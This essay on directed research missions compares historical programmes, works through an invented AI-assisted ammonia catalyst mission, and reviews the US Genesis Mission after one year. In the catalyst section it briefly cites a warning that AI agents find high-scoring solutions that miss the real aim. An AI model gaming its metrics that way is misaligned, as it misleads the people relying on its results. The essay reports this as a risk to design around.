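A directed programme may be the wrong way to organise research, even if AI can do the intellectual work and laboratories can keep up. No large AI mission has finished yet, so the main evidence on whether directed missions work comes from older programmes.

| Programme | Goal | Years | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | 1942–46 | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | First test in July 1945 |
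| Apollo | People on the Moon and safely back before 1970 | 1960–73 | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | Landing in July 1969 |
| US "war on cancer" | A cure | From 1971 | $1.6 billion at first | No general cure |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Computers that reason and converse | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Prototypes that few people wanted |
| Human Genome Project | The sequence of human DNA by 2005 | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | 92% of the sequence in April 2003 |
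| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, the first by January 2021 | From May 2020 | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | First vaccine authorised in December 2020 |

### Four programmes that reached their goals

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took up 0.4 per cent of US GDP in their most expensive years, according to a Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The same share today would be more than $120 billion a year.

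Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, so they already knew why a bomb should work when the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, but not how best to produce the fuel. The Army built plants for two fuels at once, enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State. One general, Leslie Groves, managed the whole project. It cost about 15 times the original estimate, and in 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to fund it without limit while knowing almost nothing about it.

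NASA and the armed forces had studied a Moon landing for years before President Kennedy committed to one in 1961. Logsdon recounts in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970) that Kennedy asked for a space project the United States could win, and his experts agreed on a Moon landing. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought a landing would take rockets with ten times the performance of the Soviet Union's, but nobody thought it would take a scientific breakthrough. NASA directed the work centrally and paid companies to build the hardware.

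The Human Genome Project also started with a method that worked. Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, but far too slowly for the three billion letters of the human genome, so the project put much of its effort into improving the technology. It had no single leader like General Groves. Twenty centres in six countries shared the sequencing, and two US agencies provided much of the money. The project finished two years early, according to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*. The sequence still had nearly 400 gaps, which scientists filled only in 2022. Sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the project's total budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*. The budget also covered work on other organisms, new technology, computing and ethics.

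Operation Warp Speed relied on years of earlier vaccine research. Scientists had already worked out, for a related coronavirus, how to stabilise the spike protein that the immune system needs to recognise. The US health and defence departments ran the programme and backed six vaccines of three types. They also paid for mass production before the trials had ended, so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. The first vaccine to be authorised came from Pfizer and BioNTech. Pfizer had taken no development money from the programme but had an advance order for 100 million doses. About three million people had been vaccinated by the end of December 2020, far short of the target of 20 million.

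### Two programmes that did not

In January 1971 President Nixon called for a campaign against cancer with the same concentrated effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". The most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the 1976 bicentennial, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). Some senators wanted a separate agency modelled on NASA. Many scientists objected that it would compete with other medical research for money and talent. The final law kept the National Cancer Institute within the National Institutes of Health but let it send its budget request directly to the president.

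Researchers had warned that the comparison with Apollo was wrong. Time's *The Politics of Cancer*, published that year, quotes the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who likened the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of motion. He was right about the deadline, as the US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by 34 per cent, which *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

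The war on cancer failed as a mission but did much better as a way of funding open-ended research. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* (2021) reports that the National Cancer Act of 1971 increased support for research that scientists proposed themselves, including basic science. Such research contributed a good deal to better treatments.

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, hold a conversation, translate languages and interpret pictures. Engineers on loan from competing companies worked together at a new institute in Tokyo. They chose logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and designed special machines to run these programs on many processors at once.

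The engineers built working machines, the largest with 512 processors. But nobody knew how to write down as rules everything a person uses to understand a sentence or a picture. Ordinary computers were also improving so quickly that companies saw little reason to buy special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

### Which conditions mattered

Settled science is the explanation that best fits the record. All four successful programmes began with a known principle, while cancer researchers in 1971 and computer scientists in 1982 had none that was adequate to their goals. The science need not be settled in every detail, since a mission can evidently cope with a lot of technical uncertainty as long as its scientists know how a solution would work in principle. In 1944, Manhattan Project physicists found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in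 the bomb they had planned, and they had to switch to a design they barely understood. Similarly, no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before 2020.

Stine also stresses that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal. Apollo's official list had five goals, including scientific exploration, but the landing came first. But a clear goal isn't enough. A cure for cancer by 1976 sounds just as definite, although cancer is many diseases, so "a cure" was never really one goal. The Fifth Generation project even had a numerical target for how many logical steps its machines could perform each second, but meeting it would not have produced a computer that could hold a conversation.

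Having a single customer helped the atomic bomb and Moon landing projects, because the government that paid for each was also its only user. The genome project succeeded without a main customer. It had thousands of users, but its goal was to produce data that any biologist could download. Warp Speed was in between, since the government bought the vaccines but people had to agree to take them. At the end of 2021, more than a third of Americans were still not fully vaccinated, and most of them were old enough to be. A single customer seems to matter most when the goal is to get many people to use the result.

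Backing several approaches raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of six vaccines has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent. Warp Speed's real odds were harder to judge, because all six vaccines relied on the same spike protein and could have failed together. Apollo succeeded even though NASA built hardware for only one route to the Moon, after comparing several on paper. The genome project also relied on a single sequencing method. Both could rely on one approach because their planners had good grounds for choosing it. The Fifth Generation project had much weaker grounds for committing to logic programming.

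The successful programmes all had enough money for as long as they needed it. US funding for the genome project rose every year, from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003. But the Fifth Generation project was also funded for its full ten years, and cancer researchers received far more than before. Stine's third case, US research on energy technology, cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, more than Apollo, but observers generally consider it less successful. Spending surged during the oil crises of the 1970s and shrank in the 1980s. Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that such swings discouraged private companies from investing as well.

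Logsdon thinks the American political system makes only small adjustments unless a crisis lets its leaders choose between competing groups. Kennedy decided to go to the Moon weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man in space and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed also began during crises. The genome project didn't, though it was much cheaper.

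### How far six cases can take us

Six programmes are too few to show which of the six conditions matter, or whether one can make up for another, because six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. If the Fifth Generation project had worked, people would probably now praise its planners for committing early to one approach.

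A bigger problem is that people mostly remember the successes. Foray and colleagues complain that debates about research policy refer to the Manhattan Project and Apollo with little awareness of any other programme. The Soviet Moon programme had the same goal as Apollo, relied on the same physics and also had a government as its only customer, but its rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. Historians usually blame late and inadequate funding and rivalry between the engineers in charge. Stine's study includes the half-forgotten US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was supposed to support large energy projects that industry wouldn't fund. It closed in 1986, after about six years. Nobody seems to have a complete list of national missions, so we can't calculate how often they succeed.

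Some of the best results came from programmes run very differently from Apollo, such as US agricultural research. The work was practical and publicly funded, but it had no deadline or central command. In 1940, agriculture accounted for 39 per cent of US federal research spending. The states made many of the decisions, so researchers could work on the crops and soils of their own region. Mowery and colleagues report that every study of the returns to this research has found high returns.

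### The Moon and the ghetto

In July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest at the Apollo 11 launch site and told the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, that the money would be better spent feeding people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty made Apollo look like "child's play".

The economist Richard Nelson examined this contrast in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Many people were asking why a country that could land on the Moon couldn't fix its inner cities. Nelson argued that money and political will were only part of the answer. People also disagreed about what they wanted for the cities, many organisations had to act, and often nobody knew what would work. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson observes that medicine has learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or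 cripple people, while we have made little progress in how we educate children.

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz turned the argument into three rules for when technology can solve a social problem, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

1. The technology itself contains most of what makes the solution work.
2. People can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial measures.
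3. Research improves a standard technology that already exists.

Vaccines pass all three tests. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system because most of what makes it effective is in the vial. Its effect on disease is hard to dispute, and researchers have had a basic version to improve for over two centuries. Teaching children to read fails all three tests, since the results depend so much on the teacher, the child and the school, and no method has clearly beaten the others.

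The rules explain why Warp Speed was such a good candidate for a mission. They are less useful for ruling out social problems, because some have a technical part that nobody has noticed yet. The physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested in the 1960s that technology could at least give society more time to deal with problems of poverty, food and pollution. Logsdon agreed on many such problems, but not on those that require people to change deep-seated behaviour, such as racial prejudice.

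As a target for a research mission, climate change falls somewhere between the Moon landing and urban poverty. Mowery and colleagues reject an Apollo-style programme for it because so many owners would have to replace working equipment with technology that stays cheap and reliable for decades. Foray and colleagues favour a different kind of mission, with steady support for many technologies, wide sharing of results and policies that create demand. They also want programme managers to work closely with users without letting established companies set the agenda.

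### The case for missions and its critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the best-known case for missions, notably in her 2021 book *Mission Economy*. She thinks governments should set a direction for the economy as well as repair market failures. Their goals should be bold, measurable and limited in time, and companies and researchers should be free to find different ways of reaching them. The RSA's *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy* describes the first step as turning "grand challenges" such as climate change into concrete problems. Mazzucato accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing, but thinks missions can still bring together the many people needed to solve them.

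She also argues that missions have large side benefits. In the early 1960s, for example, Apollo's guidance computer used more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, which helped manufacturers learn to produce them cheaply. But this depended on the government buying the chips for its own spacecraft, and a mission to insulate homes has no such customer.

Research on the side benefits gives mixed results. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the parts of the United States that received the most government research contracts in the Second World War were still producing more patents decades later. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's spending in the space race increased local manufacturing, but about as much as other kinds of government spending do. If they are right, local growth is a poor reason to choose a Moon landing over, say, new roads.

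NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites a more dramatic estimate, that every dollar spent on the project produced $178 of economic output. But scientists would have sequenced the genome eventually without a mission, so only the benefits of having it sooner should count in the mission's favour. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rightly asks whether such large commitments bring benefits in proportion to their cost.

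Other critics doubt that governments can choose missions well. Foss, in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, observes that official lists of grand challenges almost always include climate change and inequality but seldom sluggish economic growth. The "knowledge problem" is Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather all the local knowledge spread across an economy. This is a serious objection to a mission that has to change how millions of people heat their homes, but a much weaker one to a mission like Apollo, where the planners could hire nearly everyone whose knowledge they needed.

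### Would AI change the conditions?

AI could help most with missions that lack settled science. Powerful AI would have given cancer researchers more and better hypotheses in 1971, but they already had some good ones, including the idea that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer. In 1976 a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus found a close relative of a virus's cancer gene in the DNA of healthy birds, which changed the field. AI might have suggested that experiment sooner, but researchers would still have had to run it, using laboratory methods that were only a few years old. Even with AI, they would almost certainly not have found a cure by the 1976 deadline.

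The Fifth Generation project shows that the knowledge a mission lacks can come from outside its plan. Today's AI converses, translates and interprets pictures, much as the project's founders hoped. But it learned these skills from huge amounts of data, using neural networks and chips originally designed for video games, rather than from rules people wrote down. A mission that used AI only to perfect its chosen method could miss a better one in the same way. But AI also makes it much easier to try several methods, at least on a computer, as OpenAI did when its agents worked on both sides of the Navier–Stokes question.

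Using AI to make intellectual work cheaper would do less to cut the budgets of missions like Apollo and the Manhattan Project. About $14 billion of the $19.4 billion that Apollo cost at the time went on Saturn V rockets, spacecraft and flight operations. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and most of the rest paid for building and running the fuel plants. AI might have saved time by catching design errors early, but the United States would still have needed the plants.

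AI also can't make people agree on the goal. Stine describes US energy research as having competing goals: a variety of energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection. An AI could calculate what each option would cost and how much pollution it would prevent, but voters and their representatives would still have to decide what cleaner air is worth. Governments can avoid the choice by adopting many goals. IFP points out that the Genesis Mission, a US government AI programme whose founding order invokes the Manhattan Project, has 26 challenges, while the Manhattan Project had one goal.

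The best reply is that a good enough technology makes some of this agreement unnecessary. People who don't care about the climate buy solar panels to cut their bills, and AI that helped make clean energy cheaper would reduce the need for a political bargain. This could work for energy and for many diseases. I find it harder to see how it would work for schools, where people disagree about what children should learn as well as how to teach them.

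## How to design a research mission that uses AI

A sponsor can't conjure up missing science or public agreement, but it can pick a problem that already has both and organise the work well. That takes eight decisions, roughly in this order, because most of them depend on earlier ones:

1. Does the problem suit a directed programme at all?
2. What is the finish line, and how will people measure it?
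3. What is the critical path?
4. Which tasks should AI do?
5. Where will the experiments come from?
6. How will someone check the results?
7. Who is accountable?
8. When should the mission change course or stop?

Consider an invented example. A government wants a catalyst that makes ammonia at low pressure. Most nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia, which factories make by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst, typically above 400 °C and at more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Such pressures favour very large plants. A process that worked at 10 atmospheres could suit small ones that get their hydrogen from wind power. (The chemistry below is real, but the mission and its numbers are made up.)

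### Choosing the problem and the finish line

Channing and Ghosh list five features that make a scientific problem a good candidate for AI: systematically collected data, a clear measure of success, well-understood sources of error, repeatable experiments, and simulations that can fill gaps in the data. Ammonia synthesis is a good candidate by these criteria because chemists have studied the reaction for more than a century and can measure within hours how much ammonia a sample makes. Where these features are missing, someone often has to collect the data or build the equipment first, and doing so may be the better mission.

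The problem must also be one that existing organisations won't solve on their own. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) describe how they look for bottlenecks that no university, company or government laboratory is in a position to remove. They think most research needs no new organisation. If fertiliser companies were already testing thousands of low-pressure catalysts, the government could spend its money better elsewhere.

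A mission to develop a catalyst that makes ammonia at 10 atmospheres also needs targets for temperature, speed and durability, because a useless catalyst could meet the pressure target alone. A catalyst speeds up the reaction but doesn't change the maximum share of ammonia the gas can reach. At 400 °C, that limit is about 4 per cent at 10 atmospheres, compared with about 25 per cent at 100 atmospheres. At 200 °C and 10 atmospheres, the limit is about 50 per cent, but existing industrial catalysts are far too slow at that temperature. The goal might be a pilot reactor that makes 100 kilograms of ammonia a day for 1,000 hours, at 10 atmospheres and below 250 °C, by the end of 2031.

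ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, aims to speed up catalyst development tenfold through its CATALCHEM-E programme. The funding call, *Catalytic Application Testing for Accelerated Learning Chemistries via High-throughput Experimentation and Modeling*, asks teams to do 10 to 15 years of conventional development in 12 to 18 months, from the choice of material to tests in a reactor. The speedup is hard to verify because nobody will spend 15 years repeating the work the old way. ARPA-E partly gets around this by having teams test their methods on reactions for which industry already has a proven catalyst.

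### Planning backwards from the finish line

Suppose the search for an ammonia catalyst takes 20 weeks, learning to make the catalyst by the kilogram takes a year, the pilot reactor takes 18 months to build, and the final run takes six weeks. If the team does these steps in sequence, the mission lasts about three years. If it orders the reactor on the first day, the mission lasts less than 20 months. An AI that found the catalyst instantly would then save no time, because the team would still have to wait for the reactor. Ordering early is risky because the reactor may not suit the catalyst, but Operation Warp Speed took a similar risk by starting vaccine production early.

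The plan also has to allow for catalysts that perform worse in the reactor than in the laboratory. According to ARPA-E's *CATALCHEM-E Project Descriptions* (2026), catalyst development is slow partly because results from small tests don't always carry over to larger devices.

AI can propose compositions, run simulations, analyse measurements and choose the next batch of tests, but it shouldn't decide what counts as success. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that earn a high score without meeting the real aim. They also say that simulations should filter ideas rather than replace experiments. If the AI searches for the highest simulated reaction rate, the mission needs to judge the results by a different measure, such as the amount of ammonia leaving a reactor.

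To run experiments, a mission can build its own laboratory, hire a contract research company or borrow equipment from a partner. Marblestone and colleagues give the example of Forest Neurotech, which is developing ultrasound brain implants. It saved months of work by using another company's ultrasound chip instead of making its own. The ammonia mission might buy robots for the search, which requires thousands of similar tests, but rent space at a chemical plant for the pilot reactor, which it needs only once.

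### Checking, accountability and stopping

CATALCHEM-E uses commercial catalysts as controls at every step. If a catalyst that has run in factories for years does badly in a new robotic test, the test is probably flawed. Ammonia catalysts need another check, because some candidates contain nitrogen and can release it as ammonia without making any from the nitrogen gas supplied. Chemists can repeat the test with gas made of nitrogen-15, a heavier form of nitrogen, and see whether it ends up in the ammonia. An outside laboratory should do this before the mission spends money on scaling up a candidate.

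A mission also needs someone who is accountable for the outcome and can cancel parts of the work. In an ARPA-style programme, this is the programme manager. Convergent Research, a non-profit run by Marblestone and colleagues, sits on the boards of the organisations it launches, holds them to their most important milestones and guides changes of leadership.

They first copied their milestones from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which writes specific numerical targets into its contracts, but they couldn't forecast the right targets years ahead. Now they keep the long-term aim, revise near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which a team has to decide whether the project still makes sense. A public funder can change course too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA (2026), planned a second call worth £13.45 million to "pivot funding" in its programme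 on forecasting climate tipping points.

Flexible goals also make it easier for a struggling team to lower its target, as Helion did with its fusion prototype. To guard against this, the mission's rules can let the team change its methods freely but require the sponsor to announce and explain any change to the target. The sponsor can also write down at the start what would make it stop. For ammonia, it might cancel the pilot reactor if, after a year, no sample has reached a tenth of the required rate.

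### A million candidates and 500 tests a week

In the invented mission, AI proposes a million catalysts and the laboratory can test 500 a week. Testing them all would take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. If a computer simulation first selects the most promising 1 per cent, the laboratory can test those 10,000 in 20 weeks.

Whether this works depends on which candidates the screen rejects. Suppose only ten of the million would meet the goal, and the screen is equally likely to keep each one.

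| Share of good catalysts the screen keeps | Average number among the 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 3 | 97% |
| 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 1% (no better than picking at random) | 0.1 | 10% |

The mission needs only one good catalyst, so even a screen that discards 70 per cent of the good ones is very useful. But if it discards 90 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that the laboratory works for 20 weeks and finds nothing, and the team may then wrongly conclude that no such catalyst exists. Real screens can also make the same mistake about many similar candidates, so if all ten good catalysts belong to a family that the simulation gets wrong, the screen may discard every one.

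The mission should therefore spend some tests on candidates that the screen rejected. These tests are very unlikely to find a good candidate. If there are nine good catalysts among 990,000 rejects, 1,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. But the tests can show whether the screen works. The simulation predicts a reaction rate for every candidate, so the team can compare predictions with measurements even if all the samples are poor catalysts. If compounds from one family consistently react ten times faster than predicted, the simulation is missing something about that family.

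Suppose the nine missed catalysts all belong to a family of 20,000 compounds. Once the team has spotted the error, it can test compounds from the family at random and find a good catalyst about once in every 2,200 tests, whereas the 10,000 candidates that the screen kept contain only one. Correcting the simulation and screening the family again would be faster still. To catch errors like this, the team should spread its extra tests over many families and include the candidates whose simulated results are least certain. Setting aside 50 tests a week for rejects would lengthen the main search only from 20 weeks to about 22.

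Laboratory tests can also be wrong. If one in 100 useless samples passes by accident, the search produces about 100 false alarms alongside perhaps one real catalyst. Retesting the samples that passed takes less than two days. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans a similar sequence for its CATALCHEM-E project, with only the best candidates moving on to harder and more realistic tests.

Faster experiments would make the screen less important. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, another CATALCHEM-E participant, plans to produce thousands of catalyst samples a day. A laboratory that could both produce and test 2,000 a day would finish the whole million in less than a year and a half.

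### Who should run the mission

The main organisational forms suit different problems, and each has a recent example related to AI.

| Form | What it suits | Example | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-style programme under one manager | Risky engineering with several possible routes | CATALCHEM-E (US, 2026) | $34 million | Catalyst development ten times faster |
| Focused research organisation | A tool or data set that a whole field needs but few companies would pay for | Echo Labs (UK, 2026) | £7 million | A live model that forecasts changes in ecosystems |
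| Prize | A goal that many teams can attempt cheaply | Alzheimer's Insights AI Prize (2025–26) | $2 million | AI agents that speed up dementia research |
| Advance purchase commitment | A product that is nearly ready but has no first customer | UK chip purchase (2026) | £150 million | New chips for running AI models |
| National laboratory programme | Work that needs rare equipment and permanent staff | SYNTH-ON, National Laboratory of the Rockies (US, 2026) | $2.8 million | An automated system that develops catalysts ten times faster |
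| Company's in-house campaign | A problem the company can tackle with its own staff and computers | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes campaign (2026) | Several million dollars of computing | A solution to an open Millennium problem |

An ARPA-style manager can back competing approaches and move money between them. Ames National Laboratory, a participant in ARPA-E's CATALCHEM-E program, puts the program's total at $34 million for 12 projects, an average of just under $3 million each. ARPA-E says it expects many of its projects to fail, and it directs basic research to a different office. But CATALCHEM-E teams must also build databases that others can reuse, so a team that finds no catalyst can still produce useful data. ARPA-E described the projects in April 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

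A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit that works like a start-up. Marblestone and colleagues look for projects that need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) introduces two British ones. Echo Labs will combine large-scale measurements of ecosystems with machine learning, and Meridial, which has £14 million, is building a microscope to track connections between brain cells in living animals. Their success will depend on whether other scientists use what they build, since neither aims to deliver a cure or a product. Marblestone and colleagues stress that finding those users takes a lot of deliberate work.

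The sponsor of a prize pays only the winners, so it doesn't have to guess in advance who they will be. According to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer’s Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), its contest drew more than 180 entries, and two impressed the judges so much that each received $1 million. Both tools will be free for researchers to use. However, the judges scored entries on scientific rigour, originality and how likely they were to speed up research, so they rewarded promise rather than measured results. A prize would suit the ammonia mission badly, because few teams could afford to build a pilot reactor with only a chance of being paid back.

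An advance purchase commitment also pays for results, but it guarantees a sale for any product that qualifies. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector in $130M growth*, a press report, says the British scheme is modelled on Covid vaccine purchases and commits the government to buying chips that meet set performance standards. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the British science department, DSIT, argues that without credible early customers many chip companies will struggle to get past the prototype stage. The plan raised the commitment from £100 million to £150 million and promised awards that summer. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the awards came in December, when Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won £146.8 million between them.

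A mission can combine these forms. SYNTH-ON is a national laboratory's project, but ARPA-E pays for it. According to Chemical Online (2026), the much larger Genesis Mission combines AI with the US energy department's scientific facilities and aims to double American scientific productivity. For ammonia, a sensible combination would be an ARPA-style programme to find the catalyst and a promise to buy fertiliser from the first plants that use it.

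A company can move fastest because it needs no outside permission. OpenAI, for example, switched quickly to Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI also chose the problems and decided which results to publish, so a public sponsor with different priorities can't count on companies to do the work it wants.

### Can anyone plan a discovery?

A more basic objection to directed missions is that many valuable discoveries were unplanned and came from small projects. Biologists found CRISPR while trying to explain odd repeated sequences in the DNA of microbes, and the planners of a gene-editing mission in 1990 would have had no reason to fund that work. IFP supports directed AI projects but concedes that AI has a similar history. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading AI models, grew out of Google's efforts to improve its search results.

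In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Other researchers dispute the measure, which relies on citation patterns. The study also doesn't directly compare missions with open-ended research, because small teams can work to a strict plan. Still, the finding is a good reason not to pay for missions by cutting grants to small groups.

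Supporters of missions reply that a mission can build a tool or a data set and let others find uses for it. Marblestone and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a million letters of DNA fell from over $5,000 to less than a cent in two decades. Scientists now use sequencing to identify species from samples of air and water, a use its developers hadn't anticipated. Convergent Research launched an organisation to develop Lean, which it first saw as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs. AI systems now rely on Lean too.

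Data sets can last even longer than tools. Channing and Ghosh note that better models soon replace most AI models, while good data can stay useful for decades. Several proposals in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) would create such data sets, including a database of a million peptides (short protein-like molecules) for developing antibiotics and a map of the connections in a mammal's brain.

This reply is strong but incomplete, because someone still has to guess which tools will matter, and scientists can name only the gaps they already know about. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities would suit a focused research organisation. At the usual budget for such organisations, developing all of them would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, which a rich country could afford without cutting its funding for open-ended research.

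Sponsors can also use a mission's money to explore several ideas cheaply before committing to a large programme. ARIA's *AI Scientist* (2026) describes a call for short projects on AI systems that plan and carry out experiments. The call attracted 245 applications. ARIA doubled the budget to £6 million and funded 12 projects, at an average of £500,000 each.

AI may strengthen the case for small projects because it gives one researcher, such as Alpöge, analytical help that used to require a team. But a lone researcher with an excellent AI still can't buy a pilot reactor or measure a million peptides, so missions will probably be most useful where progress depends on equipment and data that small groups can't afford.

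## The Genesis Mission: a national AI research mission after one year

The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, is the largest public test of directed AI research missions. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The department wants to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year.

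McKenzie (2025) found that target in a department press release. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), contains neither the target nor a budget. It directs the energy secretary to build a shared AI platform and list at least 20 national challenges for it, and requires a yearly report on results, including "measurable scientific advances".

### What the platform contains

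The platform is supposed to give researchers four things they would otherwise have to arrange for themselves:

- computing, from the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud services;
- data from decades of federally funded research, in a form that AI models can learn from;
- models trained on scientific data, and AI agents that can plan and analyse experiments;
- automated laboratories that AI can direct.

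Brian Spears, who worked on predicting fusion ignition, is the mission's technical director. He wants the parts to form a loop in which experiments produce data that improve the models, and the models suggest better experiments. In the summer of 2026, the department launched the American Science Cloud, which connects the other parts. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that 342 organisations get access in the first round.

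Computing power is already in short supply. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, called the gap between what researchers could use and what the laboratories have "massive" (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Problems with the data may take longer to fix, because people have to find old records, clean them up and describe how each measurement was made.

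### From 26 challenges to 33

In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, including fusion, the electricity grid, microchips and nuclear waste. IFP notes that they came largely from research already under way at the department's 17 laboratories. By July there were 33 challenges, though some were parts of older ones, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The additions brought in other agencies. For example, the health department will look for the causes of chronic disease, and NASA will search more than 150 petabytes of space data. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more than 15 participating agencies, while FedScoop reports 20.

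According to Department of Energy slides, research teams can apply for Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months or Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase I team has to show, with numbers, that AI gives its research an advantage. The department then decides, normally after six months, whether the team can compete for a Phase II award. This design is sensible because it lets the department try many ideas cheaply and drop the weak ones.

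The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). It selected 278 projects in July, with universities leading 168 of them and national laboratories 87. In October it added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, and put the total at 297, though its own figures add up to 296. One of the October projects will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A shortage of such structures is a likely reason AI still predicts the shape of RNA badly, so this could be one of the mission's most useful awards.

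### How much of the money is new?

The headline amounts are very different kinds of money, and some of them overlap.

| Announced | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Awards, mainly to build the platform |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Funding for projects on the challenges |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Federal agencies' commitments, including data sets and facilities |
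| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Industry commitments, including computing and access to AI models |

IFP reports that most of the money in the first two rows came from the department's regular budget. A 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $265 million had gone into those two rows, regular budgets would still have supplied more than half of their $613 million total. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, goes further and argues that the department relabelled existing funds. He notes that the $320 million included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme much older than Genesis.

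The $5 billion is harder to break down. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department planned to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, while NASA expected to contribute over $100 million in the next few years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced about $500 million for test beds and data sets. With the Energy Department's roughly $250 million for research awards, the total is around $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5 billion. The largest item, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, depended on a budget that Congress had not yet passed.

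Much of the industry contribution is in kind. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Such credits help a laboratory that is short of computing, but they can't pay for a furnace or a technician. If companies value the credits at the price they charge customers, providing them costs less than the amount pledged.

Congress has so far been reluctant to add much funding. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support Genesis. A Senate committee's draft offered up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, Genesis's share of the US economy would be less than a twentieth of Apollo's at its peak.

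### Nuclear plants in half the time

One of the clearest targets is for conventional nuclear power, where the U.S. Department of Energy wants AI to make projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. The largest award announced in July, $60 million over three years, funds this work.

The target has no baseline and no date. The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took a little over ten years to build. Half that time, about five years, is roughly what the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey took in the 1960s. A project could therefore meet the target by matching the pace of American builders in the 1960s, or miss it if the baseline were a country that builds faster. "Operating costs" also needs a definition, since it could include or exclude fuel and major repairs.

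Halving the schedule would also require faster construction, and there is little evidence yet that AI can deliver it. Suppose a plant takes three years to design and license and seven years to build. Even if AI made design and licensing instant, the project would take seven years instead of ten, which is only 1.4 times as fast.

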